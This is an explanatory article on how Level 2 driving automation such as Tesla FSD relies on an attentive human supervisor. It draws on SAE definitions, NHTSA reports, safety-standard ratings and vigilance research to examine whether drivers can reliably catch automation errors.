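# The supervising human driver as the safety fallback in Level 2 driving automation

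## What Level 2 driving automation asks of the driver

Level 2 driving automation steers, brakes and accelerates a car continuously while a human driver supervises it and remains responsible for the driving. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. These features are now common in some markets. China's industry ministry put the penetration rate of Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles at 70.5 percent in July 2026, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. That figure presumably counts only new cars, not every car on the road.

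All of these systems make mistakes, some of them dangerous. Makers argue that the cars are safe anyway because an attentive driver catches the errors, which makes the driver part of the safety design, as the brakes are. SAE International, a professional body of vehicle engineers, defines the driver's role.

### Who does what at each level

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the driving. It defines the "dynamic driving task" as the second-by-second work of driving in traffic, excluding the choice of destination and route. The task includes motion control (steering, accelerating and braking) and "object and event detection and response" (watching the road, recognising what is on it, and reacting). *Levels of Automation*, a guide from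 the US carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, describes the task in much the same way but also lists deciding when to change lanes, turn and signal.

SAE treats fallback as a separate function. Fallback is the response when the system breaks down or the car leaves the feature's operational design domain, meaning the conditions the maker designed it for, such as certain roads, weather and speeds.

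| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A user who stands ready to take over |
| 4 | System, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

The Level 2 row is slightly simplified, because a Level 2 system does detect some things, such as the lane lines it follows. But SAE assumes that there are events the system cannot recognise or respond to, and the driver has to handle these. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes one such event, which led to a crash on an expressway in China's Jiangxi province in October 2025. A Changan Qiyuan A07 in assisted-driving mode failed to detect a semi-trailer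 that had broken down in the travel lane. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel about 360 metres. The collision killed a family of three. Official investigators named the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system as the primary causes.

Under SAE's definitions, a Level 2 system that misses a stalled trailer has not necessarily failed. SAE reserves "system failure" for malfunctions and excludes momentary lapses caused by the inherent limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 design. By these definitions, a driver who brakes for the trailer is "supervising", and "fallback" begins only when something breaks or the car leaves the conditions the system was designed for. In ordinary usage, the fallback is whoever must bring the car to safety when the automation fails or errs, which includes both jobs. The ordinary sense is more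 useful for thinking about safety, because in both cases avoiding a crash depends on the driver noticing the problem.

At Level 3 the system also watches the road. The person in the driver's seat may stop supervising but must respond when the car issues what SAE calls a request to intervene. The system can then keep driving for at least several seconds while the person prepares to take over. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a Russian newspaper's guide to the levels, credits Honda with selling the first Level 3 car, in 2021; Mercedes-Benz followed.

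SAE distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, which is the readiness to notice an alert. Its example is a fire alarm, which a person can notice ringing without having monitored it. A Level 3 user needs only to be receptive, but a Level 2 driver has to monitor. SAE states that even a driver using only adaptive cruise control should not wait for an alert before looking for trouble. Many errors trigger no alert. Engineers call these silent failures, and a Level 2 driver has to detect them unaided.

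Under SAE's standard, the driver also decides whether the road and weather are suitable for a Level 2 feature. SAE expects a Level 3 feature to detect the limits of its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, and to prevent its own operation outside them. It does not expect this of a Level 2 feature, though some manufacturers build in limits anyway.

Drivers must watch the road with any Level 2 system, though some systems require a hand on the wheel and others do not. Kommersant's shorthand for Level 2, "hands off", can mislead because SAE's definition of the level does not mention hands. Its shorthand for Level 3, "eyes off", is sound.

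### Why a car that drives through a city can still be Level 2

A car that can handle roundabouts and unprotected turns is still Level 2 if the driver must constantly supervise it. A higher level does not necessarily mean better software.

Under SAE's definitions, the manufacturer assigns the level, which expresses how it intends to divide the work between system and human. SAE holds that no practical set of tests could determine a feature's level from outside. The capabilities SAE lists for each level are minimums, so a Level 2 feature may do much more than keep the car centred in its lane. Similarly, a robotaxi feature being developed for Level 4 remains Level 4 even with a test driver aboard to catch errors, because that is the product the company is designing. SAE does not allow fractional levels, but Chinese carmakers have advertised "L2.9" driving. City News Service expects this practice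 to lose its effectiveness under China's new mandatory standards, the first of which takes effect in January 2027.

Tesla relies on this point in *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The company calls the level "fundamentally a delineation of responsibility". However sophisticated FSD becomes, it remains Level 2 as long as Tesla's design requires the driver to supervise.

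SAE International uses "role" to mean the role that the design assigns to a person, whatever that person is actually doing. It gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road with adaptive cruise control on. That person is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. A buyer can therefore learn from a Level 2 label who is supposed to be watching the road, but finding out whether anyone is watching requires empirical evidence.

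The new edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), issued in September, has blunter short descriptions of the levels. It now describes Level 2 as support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary and driver intervention when needed". SAE warns that these descriptions do not replace the formal definitions, but they state the driver's job where a casual reader will see it.

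### The systems on the road

The older Level 2 systems mainly keep the car centred in its lane and at a distance from the car in front, though some versions also change lanes. Tesla's Autopilot gained automatic steering in 2015, General Motors launched Super Cruise in 2017, and Ford followed with BlueCruise in 2021. These systems are best suited to highways, and when the car leaves the highway, most of the assistance stops and the driver resumes driving. Tesla expects drivers to keep hold of the wheel while using Autopilot. Super Cruise and BlueCruise allow hands-free driving on roads that General Motors and Ford have mapped for this purpose, while a camera monitors the driver.

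FSD belongs to a newer group of systems that attempt the whole trip. Tesla says it can merge, take exits, stop at traffic lights, navigate roundabouts, turn at intersections and steer around obstacles, all using eight cameras. According to the dossier, FSD is available in countries including the United States, China, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, and has been used for more than 6.5 billion miles of driving. Tesla's Chinese rivals XPeng and Li Auto moved their city-driving assistance to the same kind of software in 2024, and they also rely on the driver to supervise.

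The software is an end-to-end driving network, which is a neural network that turns camera images into a driving path with few or no hand-written driving rules. In more traditional software, one component finds the lanes, vehicles and signals, another predicts where everything will move, and a planner then picks a path according to rules and penalties that engineers wrote. An engineer can read the planner's rule about red lights. To build an end-to-end network, engineers instead show it a very large number of clips of human driving and adjust its internal numbers until its path resembles the one the humans took. If the car stops at red lights, it does so because the people in the clips did. Tesla describes its network as imitating good human driving, and calls its collision avoidance and its handling of traffic rules "natural emergent properties" of the training. The two approaches overlap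 in practice, since older systems also used neural networks to interpret camera images, and makers can add hand-written checks to an end-to-end network. The end-to-end approach copes with situations that nobody thought to write a rule for, but engineers can't find out where it will go wrong by reading through its rules.

The newer group of systems changes the driver's mix of work more than the amount of responsibility. Someone using a lane-centring system still makes the turns and handles the junctions, which means doing some driving on every trip. FSD starts manoeuvres by itself, and the driver has to judge each one, often without having requested it.

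### One ordinary drive

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes to establish their probable cause and issues safety recommendations, but cannot enforce them. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars running FSD, covering an estimated 2.88 million Teslas. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), states that a driver using Level 2 automation "remains fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws. The document is also a fair guide to the errors a supervising driver may have to catch.

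A hypothetical half-hour commute with FSD illustrates what is left for the driver to do. The route includes a residential street, some traffic lights, a stretch of highway, and an office car park. The driver enters the destination and engages the system, and the car pulls out.

1. Decide whether to use the system at all. Low sun, fog or snow over the lane markings might be reasons to drive by hand. SAE leaves this judgement with the driver for the whole trip, so a change in the weather reopens it.

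2. On the residential street, watch the road as if driving, and also watch what the car is doing about it. Spotting the cyclist is half the job; the other half is noticing whether the car has begun to make room. SAE does allow for brief glances away, to read a sign or adjust the radio, as in any other car.

3. At a red light, check the signal and keep checking. NHTSA had six crash reports in which a Tesla on FSD entered an intersection against a red light and hit or was hit by other vehicles, along with 18 complaints about the system's behaviour at red lights. In at least some of the incidents the car appeared to have come to a complete stop first, and then driven off while the light was still red. A driver who relaxes once the car has stopped has relaxed too early.

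4. In a turn, make sure that the car is heading for the correct side of the road. NHTSA also collected reports of FSD entering opposing lanes during or after a turn, and of attempts to turn into a road past wrong-way signs.

5. On the highway, keep looking far enough ahead to see the stalled vehicle or the roadworks, and check the mirrors when the car starts a lane change. On most days nothing will happen here. The driver has to go on looking anyway, with very little else to do.

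6. Mind the speed. Tesla has asked European authorities to let FSD exceed the detected limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. Under NHTSA's account of Level 2, obeying the law is the driver's business whichever of them chose the speed.

7. Notice when the car itself is faulty. SAE's example is a sticking brake caliper that pulls the car slightly to the left each time it slows. The Level 2 driver should feel the drift and correct it, or switch the feature off.

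8. Take over the entire task at once, whenever any of this calls for it. The system must let go immediately when the driver steers, brakes or otherwise asks for control, but the standard gives the Level 2 driver no several-second handover of the kind that a Level 3 user gets.

FSD also monitors the driver during the trip, and Tesla says its warnings escalate to a controlled stop if the driver ignores them. Those warnings respond to signs of inattention, so a driver who is watching the road but fails to notice that the car has misjudged a junction may get no warning.

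The driver also needs enough time to do the last item on the list. In some of the reports that NHTSA collected, FSD appeared to move into an opposing lane with "little notice to a driver or opportunity to intervene". NHTSA's investigators therefore set out to examine whether some of the system's unexpected manoeuvres prevent the supervision that Level 2 requires.

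## The claim that an attentive driver makes imperfect automation safe

Tesla makes the fullest published argument for supervised driving in the dossier it prepared for European approval of FSD. It concedes that some measures of FSD's performance "may not reflect perfection", but argues that FSD's safety is "not contingent on flawless performance". Tesla says safety comes from the software combined with limits that depend on the driving context, driver monitoring, owner education and in-car warnings. It argues that judging FSD by its manoeuvres alone would misunderstand the design.

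Tesla's tests on fixed routes through six European cities illustrate the claim. FSD passed 98.9 percent of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. Tesla nevertheless counted no safety-critical events in the whole programme of more than 230,000 tests, including those at roundabouts. A car can fail a roundabout test without endangering anyone, and when a failure is dangerous, the driver can step in.

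Tesla also expects the software to make up for some of the driver's lapses, because it tracks the road continuously. The claim is that the driver and the software cover for each other, while the monitoring system makes sure the driver pays attention.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in 2026 and similarly attributed the system's safety to "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver" in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, whereas Tesla claims that driving with FSD is safer than driving by hand.

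### What has to be true

For the argument to work, all of the following have to hold:

1. The driver is watching when the software errs. Looking at a phone two minutes earlier does no harm, but looking at it during the error may be fatal.
2. A driver who is watching notices the error. In a silent failure, the only clues are the car's movement and the road ahead.
3. A driver who notices does the right thing within the time budget, which is the time between the first visible sign of the error and the crash.
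4. The monitoring system, the warnings and the owner's education keep drivers watching, month after month.
5. The errors that get past the driver cause fewer crashes than the same person would have had without the system. Tesla needs this because it claims an improvement on manual driving.

To prevent a crash when the automation makes an error, the driver must be watching the road, notice the error and act in time. Driver monitoring mostly improves the watching, but a driver who is watching the road can still notice the error a second too late and crash.

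### Putting the argument into numbers

A critical error is an action or omission of the automation that ends in a crash unless the driver corrects it. The miss probability is the probability that the driver fails to correct one. The crash rate is then:

crashes per mile = (critical errors per mile × miss probability) + crashes per mile from other causes

The other causes include being hit from behind at a red light, which neither the software nor the driver could have done much about. The miss probability comes from the chain:

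miss probability = 1 − P(watching) × P(noticing, if watching) × P(acting in time, if noticed)

Suppose that the driver is watching during 95 percent of critical errors, notices 98 percent of the errors that occur while watching, and reacts in time to 97 percent of those. These figures are illustrative, as are all others in this section without a cited source. Even with these high rates, the driver fails to correct roughly 10 percent of critical errors, since 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 is about 0.90. If the software makes one critical error every 2,000 miles, the car crashes about once every 20,600 miles.

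A supervised car is therefore safe only if its errors are very rare or its driver is extremely reliable. For a driver to miss only 1 error in 500, each of the three steps could fail only about once in 1,500 attempts. Doing one step well can't make up for doing another badly. A driver who is looking away during 1 error in 20 will miss at least 1 in 20, however quick their reflexes.

Tesla offers some evidence about whether drivers pay attention. In 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America, the monitoring system had warned the driver within the preceding seven seconds. Tesla takes this as a sign of high attentiveness and uses it to support a request that FSD be free to start manoeuvres whatever the monitoring system has detected about the driver's state.

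That 2.5 percent could be too high an estimate of inattention, because a warning may have brought the driver's eyes back before the car moved, or too low, because a driver who stares at the road while thinking about work may never trigger one. More importantly, the figure comes from ordinary lane changes. The formula requires the share of drivers who are watching when the software makes a critical error, and that could be quite different. The average understates how well drivers do if the errors mostly happen at busy junctions, where people tend to be alert, and overstates it if they mostly happen on quiet expressways, as in the Jiangxi crash.

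Averages across drivers are also misleading. Suppose nine in ten drivers miss 1 critical error in 1,000, while the remaining tenth miss 1 in 5. If they all face the same number of errors, the fleet misses about 1 in 48, and the inattentive tenth account for about 96 percent of the misses. The claim that an attentive driver catches the errors could therefore be true of nearly every owner and still describe the fleet's safety poorly.

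### How better software can lead to more crashes

Under the formula, if engineers cut the software's error rate to a tenth, crashes from missed errors would also fall to a tenth only if drivers remained just as likely to miss each error.

Suppose the software makes one critical error every 2,000 miles and the driver misses 1 in 500 of them. Missed errors then cause one crash per million miles. Engineers improve the software until it makes one critical error every 20,000 miles. If the driver still missed 1 in 500, there would be one crash per 10 million miles. But after months in which almost nothing goes wrong, the driver misses 1 in 25. There is now one crash per 500,000 miles, twice the rate before the software improved.

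If the software's error rate falls by a factor of *k* and the driver's probability of missing an error rises by a factor of *j*, the rate of crashes from missed errors is multiplied by *j*/*k*. Better software therefore reduces these crashes only if *j* is smaller than *k*. In the example, *k* is 10 and *j* is 20, so the crash rate doubles.

This effect has a limit. A driver who misses 1 in 500 errors can get at most 500 times worse, by missing every error, so cutting the software's errors by a factor of more than 500 will reduce these crashes even if the driver falls asleep. The worrying range is in the middle, where errors are too rare to keep the driver alert but too common for the car to drive safely without supervision. The following table extends the example in both directions.

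| Miles per critical error | Errors the driver misses | Miles per crash from missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 1,000,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 25 | 500,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 10 | 2,000,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 4,000,000 |

The software improves tenfold with each row, but safety gets worse between the second row and the third. Whether such a decline occurs depends on how steeply the miss probability rises, which experiments need to measure.

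There are at least two reasons to expect some rise. The familiar one is psychological. People's attention declines during long, uneventful monitoring, and they check a machine less once it has worked well for a while.

The other reason would apply even if the driver's attention never changed. Some errors are easier to catch than others, and an update may remove the easy ones first. Suppose 90 of every 100 critical errors are blatant, and the driver always catches them. The other 10 are subtle, and the driver misses 1 in 50 of these. Overall the driver misses 1 in 500, as in the second row of the table. If engineers then fix all the blatant errors and none of the subtle ones, the software makes a tenth as many critical errors, but the driver now misses 1 in 50 of them, so the crash rate does not change.

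From there, the driver only has to become twice as likely to miss a subtle error to reach the 1 in 25 in the third row. So the twentyfold rise in the example could come from a change in the mix of errors plus a fairly modest loss of attention. The change in the mix can't increase crashes by itself, since removing an error never adds a crash. A maker who concentrates on removing the errors that drivers tend to miss will reduce crashes by a larger percentage than errors.

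The error rate also depends on the driver. A cautious driver switches the system off when it starts to rain, but one who has come to trust the system may leave it on. It will then operate in harder conditions and probably make more errors per mile.

A maker therefore can't measure the miss probability with one version of the software and assume it still applies after a major update, because the drivers and the errors may both have changed.

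### Koopman and Osyk's safety-driver argument

Companies that test autonomous cars on public roads face the same difficulty, because they rely on a trained employee behind the wheel, a "safety driver", to catch the mistakes of unfinished software. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car and its supervisor as one system. Its total failure rate includes the automation's failure rate multiplied by the fraction of those failures that the supervisor doesn't handle. This product is the first term of the crash-rate formula.

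Koopman and Osyk argue that a credible safety case for such testing should show that the supervisor is alert, can respond in time, and handles the failure adequately, and that the automation's "failure profile" is compatible with effective human supervision. A company with excellent supervisors could still miss the last requirement if its software failed too suddenly for anyone to react, or so rarely that nobody could stay ready. The reports to NHTSA of FSD moving into an opposing lane with little notice raise the problem of sudden failure.

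They also argue that human performance varies nonlinearly with the failure rate, so that supervision becomes harder as the automation matures. This complicates any plan to start with close supervision and relax it as the software improves. In the middle of the table above, supervisors would need more support than they did at the start, because they see fewer failures to remind them why they are needed.

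Koopman and Osyk suggest that a similar approach could be used for highly capable production cars that still need a driver. If anything, the argument looks stronger for these cars, because a test company can train its safety drivers, limit their shifts and review their performance, while a car owner drives without such oversight and may be tired. MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, goes further, stating that research has shown humans to be poor safety drivers. It suggests that systems relying on human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones, because people need time to grasp a situation and lack formal training on their own cars' automation.

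### How ISO 26262 gives credit for a driver

Car engineers had a method for relying on drivers to avoid harm long before anyone sold a car that steers itself through a city. ISO 26262, the industry's standard for functional safety, covers the dangers that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where the hazard would matter, and by its controllability, which is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

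Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, show how this works in research for NHTSA on a generic lane-centring system. There are four controllability classes:

- C0, controllable in general
- C1, simply controllable
- C2, normally controllable
- C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable

The three ratings together determine how rigorously engineers must guard against the malfunction, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest. The least risky combinations need only ordinary quality management. A hazard that could kill someone and can arise in everyday driving gets a D if the driver could hardly control it, a C if it is normally controllable, and a B if it is simply controllable. A driver who can easily control the hazard therefore lowers the requirement on the electronics by two levels.

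The rating assumes an average driver who is in suitable condition and has standard training, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) observe in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the classes also assume an attentive driver. In the formula, controllability covers whether a driver who is already watching will notice and act in time. Assuming that the driver is watching is reasonable when a person is steering, since someone who stops watching will soon leave the lane. It is a much bigger assumption when the car steers itself.

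Becker and colleagues concluded from reports of drivers misusing Level 2 systems that they could not always assume a driver ready to take over at once. They also cited conflicting evidence on how long an inattentive driver needs to respond. In one study, drivers started steering about 0.7 seconds after a warning, while in others they took around 10 seconds to refocus on the road. Becker and colleagues therefore rated Level 2 lane centring twice, once for a system whose design keeps the driver engaged and once for a system whose design does not.

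| Hazard | Driver engaged | Driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Car steers too little and leaves the lane | B | D |
| Car steers too much and leaves the lane | D | D |
| Lane centring stops unexpectedly | B | D |
| Control passes badly between driver and system | B | D |
| Lane centring interferes with other vehicle systems | B | D |

For four of the five hazards, changing the assumption about the driver raises the requirement from B to D, the strictest level. A maker who wants the lower rating must ensure that drivers stay engaged, which is why Tesla's case relies so heavily on monitoring. The hazard in the second row, the car suddenly steering too hard, is rated D even with an engaged driver, which in this scheme means that it is considered difficult or impossible to control. This rating is an engineering judgement about a generic system rather than a measurement, but it agrees with Koopman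 and Osyk's point that some failures don't suit human supervision.

Becker and colleagues also identified a hazard in the monitoring itself, because if lane centring switches off when the driver isn't paying attention, nobody may be steering. One way to deal with this is to bring the car to a controlled stop, as FSD does when the driver ignores its warnings.

However, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and an end-to-end network that misjudges a junction may be working as its engineers built it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti et al., 2025), a report by the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives the example of a camera system that stops detecting objects in heavy fog. It classes a driver's inattention as "indirect misuse" under the standard, because inattention does not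 cause the car's error but makes that error harder to control.

ISO 21448 covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, but not what the TNO report calls abuse, such as driving while incapable of taking over. A maker who follows the standard must therefore include foreseeable driver distraction in its safety analysis, even if the distracted driver ignored the manual.

### When two imperfect drivers are better than one

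Defenders of supervised driving can reply that it doesn't require a perfect car or a perfect driver. The essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* argues that nobody expects a test car or its safety driver to be perfect, and that the question is how much risk is tolerable. It compares them with teenage learners, whom the public already accepts on the road with an adult beside them.

The reply is correct for any given software. If the software would cause a crash every 20,000 miles on its own, adding a driver who misses 1 error in 25 reduces that to one every 500,000 miles. Any driver who catches some errors improves on the software alone, unless they cause new crashes by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment. This does not contradict MITRE's suggestion that reliance on human fallback could be more dangerous than full automation, because a company that counts on a driver can release software that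 it would not release for unsupervised use.

Making supervised automation safer than the human driving alone is harder. Leaving aside crashes that nobody in the car could prevent, the critical-error rate times the miss probability has to be lower than the rate at which the same person would crash when driving by hand. Suppose this person would crash once every 700,000 miles by hand. They would be safer supervising the original software in the worked example, with one crash per million miles, but less safe supervising the improved software, with one per 500,000. Either version with a driver is still far safer than the software by itself.

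The driver and the software work best together when they have different weaknesses. Software doesn't get drunk or sleepy, and FSD's cameras cover every direction at once. A human can work out what a police officer's wave means, or why all the cars ahead are swerving around something. If both have trouble with the same things, such as low sun or an unlit trailer at night, the driver will miss many of the errors that matter most.

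A person who would have spotted the stalled trailer while driving may miss it while supervising, so adding a good driver's record to a good computer's record overstates how well they will do together. The comparison with learners has a similar weakness. A learner's frequent mistakes keep the supervising adult alert, and the adult can stop supervising once the learner is good enough. The driver of a Level 2 car has to keep supervising even after the system's mistakes become rare.

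Automatic emergency braking combines the same two imperfect drivers in a different way. The human drives and stays busy, while the software watches for an imminent crash, a rare event that people get bored waiting for. The European Transport Safety Council, in *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, asked RDW to publish evidence that FSD brings safety benefits beyond those of the emergency braking and lane-keeping systems that the EU already requires. Tesla reports fewer collisions with FSD than with manually driven Teslas that have such features, but cautions that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather or time of day.

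## Why attention declines during long monitoring

A supervising driver spends most of the time watching for something that rarely happens. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the Second World War and have found that people get worse at it over time, often within half an hour, even when they are trying hard. They call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. It mainly makes a driver who is watching the road less likely to notice an error. Drivers who stop watching because they have learned to trust the car are a separate problem.

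### Mackworth's clock

During World War II, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's book *Workload Transition*.

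Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler display, the Clock Test, and published his results in 1948. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one per second. Now and then it skipped a step, which was the signal the participant had to report. Shalev puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in 100, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts it at about 12 per half-hour, or one in 150.

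In one two-hour monitoring session, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the session. Later experiments with many other tasks showed similar timing. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried several ways of keeping people alert. Shalev reports that a 30-minute break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Some participants had to listen for a telephone message while they watched the clock. They performed worse overall while waiting for it, but improved sharply when it came and urged them to try harder. Others had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a "danger zone" after an hour, when they should expect more signals, but this made no difference. If drivers are at all like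 Mackworth's participants, a rest or a well-timed prompt will help them more than an owner's manual that explains why supervision matters.

### Failing to see, or waiting to be sure

A person may miss a signal because they can't tell it from the harmless events around it, or because they half-notice it and decide it isn't worth a response. Signal detection theory separates these causes. Sensitivity is the ability to tell signals from harmless events, and the criterion is how much evidence a person wants before responding. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate (the share of signals that get a response) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events that get one).

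In the simplest version of the theory:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A higher c means a stricter criterion. As an invented example, suppose a driver watches 1,000 dangerous events and 1,000 harmless ones early in a drive, and the same number of each later on.

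| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the drive | 900 | 100 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 783 | 37 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 783 | 217 | 1.6 | 0 |

The driver misses 217 dangers in each of the later cases, up from 100. Only the false alarms show whether the cause is a stricter criterion or lower sensitivity. A driver with a stricter criterion sees the car edge towards the kerb but waits a little longer for it to correct itself, while one with lower sensitivity no longer distinguishes that movement from the car's usual wobble.

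Misses affect the crash rate whatever their cause, but the remedy may depend on the cause. In many laboratory studies, the decline in detection came mostly from people adopting a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, perhaps because they learned during the session how rare signals were. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to detect, events come quickly, or people have to hold a comparison in memory. People who first practise with frequent signals do better later, even when signals become rare. This suggests that some practice with frequent simulated errors might help Level 2 drivers, though results from laboratory displays may not carry over to driving.

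### What makes the decline worse

People find rare signals harder to detect than common ones and respond to them more slowly. Signals are also harder to detect when people are unsure where they will appear, and people tend to favour the places where they expect one. Brief signals are easier to miss, and longer exposure helps up to about four seconds.

When more harmless events go by each minute, people detect fewer signals and their detection tends to decline more steeply over time, even if signals make up the same share of the events. Irregular timing makes this worse because the watcher can't rest between events.

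Much of this describes a supervising driver's job. The car's errors are rare and may come from any direction, and on a busy street the driver has to check a steady stream of manoeuvres that are nearly all fine. Drivers may also watch for hours. In a sentry-duty simulation described in the same chapter, soldiers took longer to detect pop-up targets as a three-hour watch went on. The researchers suggested limiting such duty to an hour or less.

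The evidence on complicated tasks is less consistent. When people monitored three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. But other experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. Practice may explain part of the difference. In one experiment, people who had practised a task over several hundred trials, until their responses were automatic, performed steadily for the whole session. Experienced drivers probably brake automatically when the car ahead brakes, but judging whether the software has picked the wrong lane for a turn probably takes deliberate thought, at least for a new owner.

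### Too much work or too little

Psychologists disagree about why the decline happens. One explanation is that monitoring is hard work, which uses up mental resources faster than the person can replenish them. *Boring but Demanding* (Mishler and Chen, 2023) cites a 2008 paper by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews among the evidence for this explanation. Self-reports support it, since people who have just finished a vigilance task usually describe it as stressful and rate its mental workload as high, even though they have done little except sit and look.

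The rival explanation is underload. The watcher has too little to do, so arousal drops or the mind wanders. Some researchers have found that heart rate and breathing slow as performance declines, which fits this account.

The two theories make opposite predictions for a supervising driver. If watching depletes the driver, attention should suffer most in dense traffic, where there is more to check, and an extra task should reduce it further. The best remedies would be rest breaks and limits on where people can use the system. If the driver is underloaded, attention should suffer most on an empty highway, and a little conversation should help. *Underload on the Road*, a review of research on partial automation, points out that most of these systems are designed for highways, which are already monotonous, and that automation leaves the driver even less to do there.

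Both explanations may be right. Mind-wandering may itself use up mental resources, leaving a bored driver less attention for the road.

### Watching for hazards in an automated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the decrement appears in automated driving. Participants watched the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. By the end, they were detecting 30 percent fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reacted more slowly and described the monitoring as demanding and distressing.

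The same researchers ran a follow-up in 2019, which Mishler and Chen cite as evidence for overload. Sixty drivers, most of them students, travelled through simulated fog past cars waiting at intersections, and pressed a button if one stuck out into their lane. Each driver passed either 15 or 30 cars a minute, with the cars either alternating between left and right or appearing on a random side. Drivers caught fewer hazards when the cars were more frequent or the side was unpredictable, as the depletion theory predicts. The theory also predicts a steeper decline over time under heavier demands, but the decline did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

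Mishler and Chen tested the theories more directly by giving some participants an extra task. All 117 participants watched a 45-minute video of a partially automated drive in which 1,350 cars came the other way, about one every two seconds. Sixty-eight of these cars crossed the centre line, and each time the participant had to press the space bar within five seconds. One group had only this task. A second group also answered eight spoken general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third group instead answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph, while doing the same monitoring task.

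Mishler and Chen divided the 68 hazards into four equal blocks, in order of appearance. The averages across all three groups were as follows.

| Block of hazards | Detected | Missed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.03 s |
| Second | 96.6% | 3.4% | 1.05 s |
| Third | 93.4% | 6.6% | 1.12 s |
| Fourth | 93.8% | 6.2% | 1.11 s |

The share of hazards missed rose almost fivefold, although the fall in detection looks small. If critical errors followed the same pattern, crashes from missed errors would also rise almost fivefold. The slower responses matter much less, because a delay of 0.09 seconds at 100 km/h adds about 2.5 metres of travel.

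Sensitivity fell and the criterion became stricter. The criterion may have shifted because hazards had been more frequent in the practice session, leading participants to expect too many when the drive began. But the group that answered general-knowledge questions had the same practice, and its criterion shifted less.

Drivers asked questions unrelated to the road detected the most hazards overall, 98.0 percent against 94.5 percent for each of the other groups. Depletion alone can't easily explain why extra work helped. Underload alone can't easily explain why questions about the road didn't help, since they should have worked at least as well. Mishler and Chen conclude that both causes are at work. They suggest that any question makes a bored driver more alert, but a question about the road also competes for visual attention, so the two effects cancel out. This explanation is plausible,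 although they arrived at it after seeing the results.

### Passive fatigue and sleepiness

Tiredness can also come from doing too little for too long, which researchers call passive fatigue. In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, Körber and colleagues (2015) studied this kind of fatigue during a partially automated highway drive in a simulator. They regarded such a drive as a natural setting for it because the driver's only task is to monitor the system.

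Experiments in real cars give the idea some support. Biondi, Lohani and colleagues (2018) had people drive a Tesla Model S with and without Autopilot. With Autopilot on, the drivers were less physiologically aroused and responded more slowly to a detection task in their peripheral vision. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement*, describe the evidence on mental workload as mixed, with some studies finding that it falls during Level 2 driving and others finding otherwise. The evidence does not show that these systems reliably make people drowsy.

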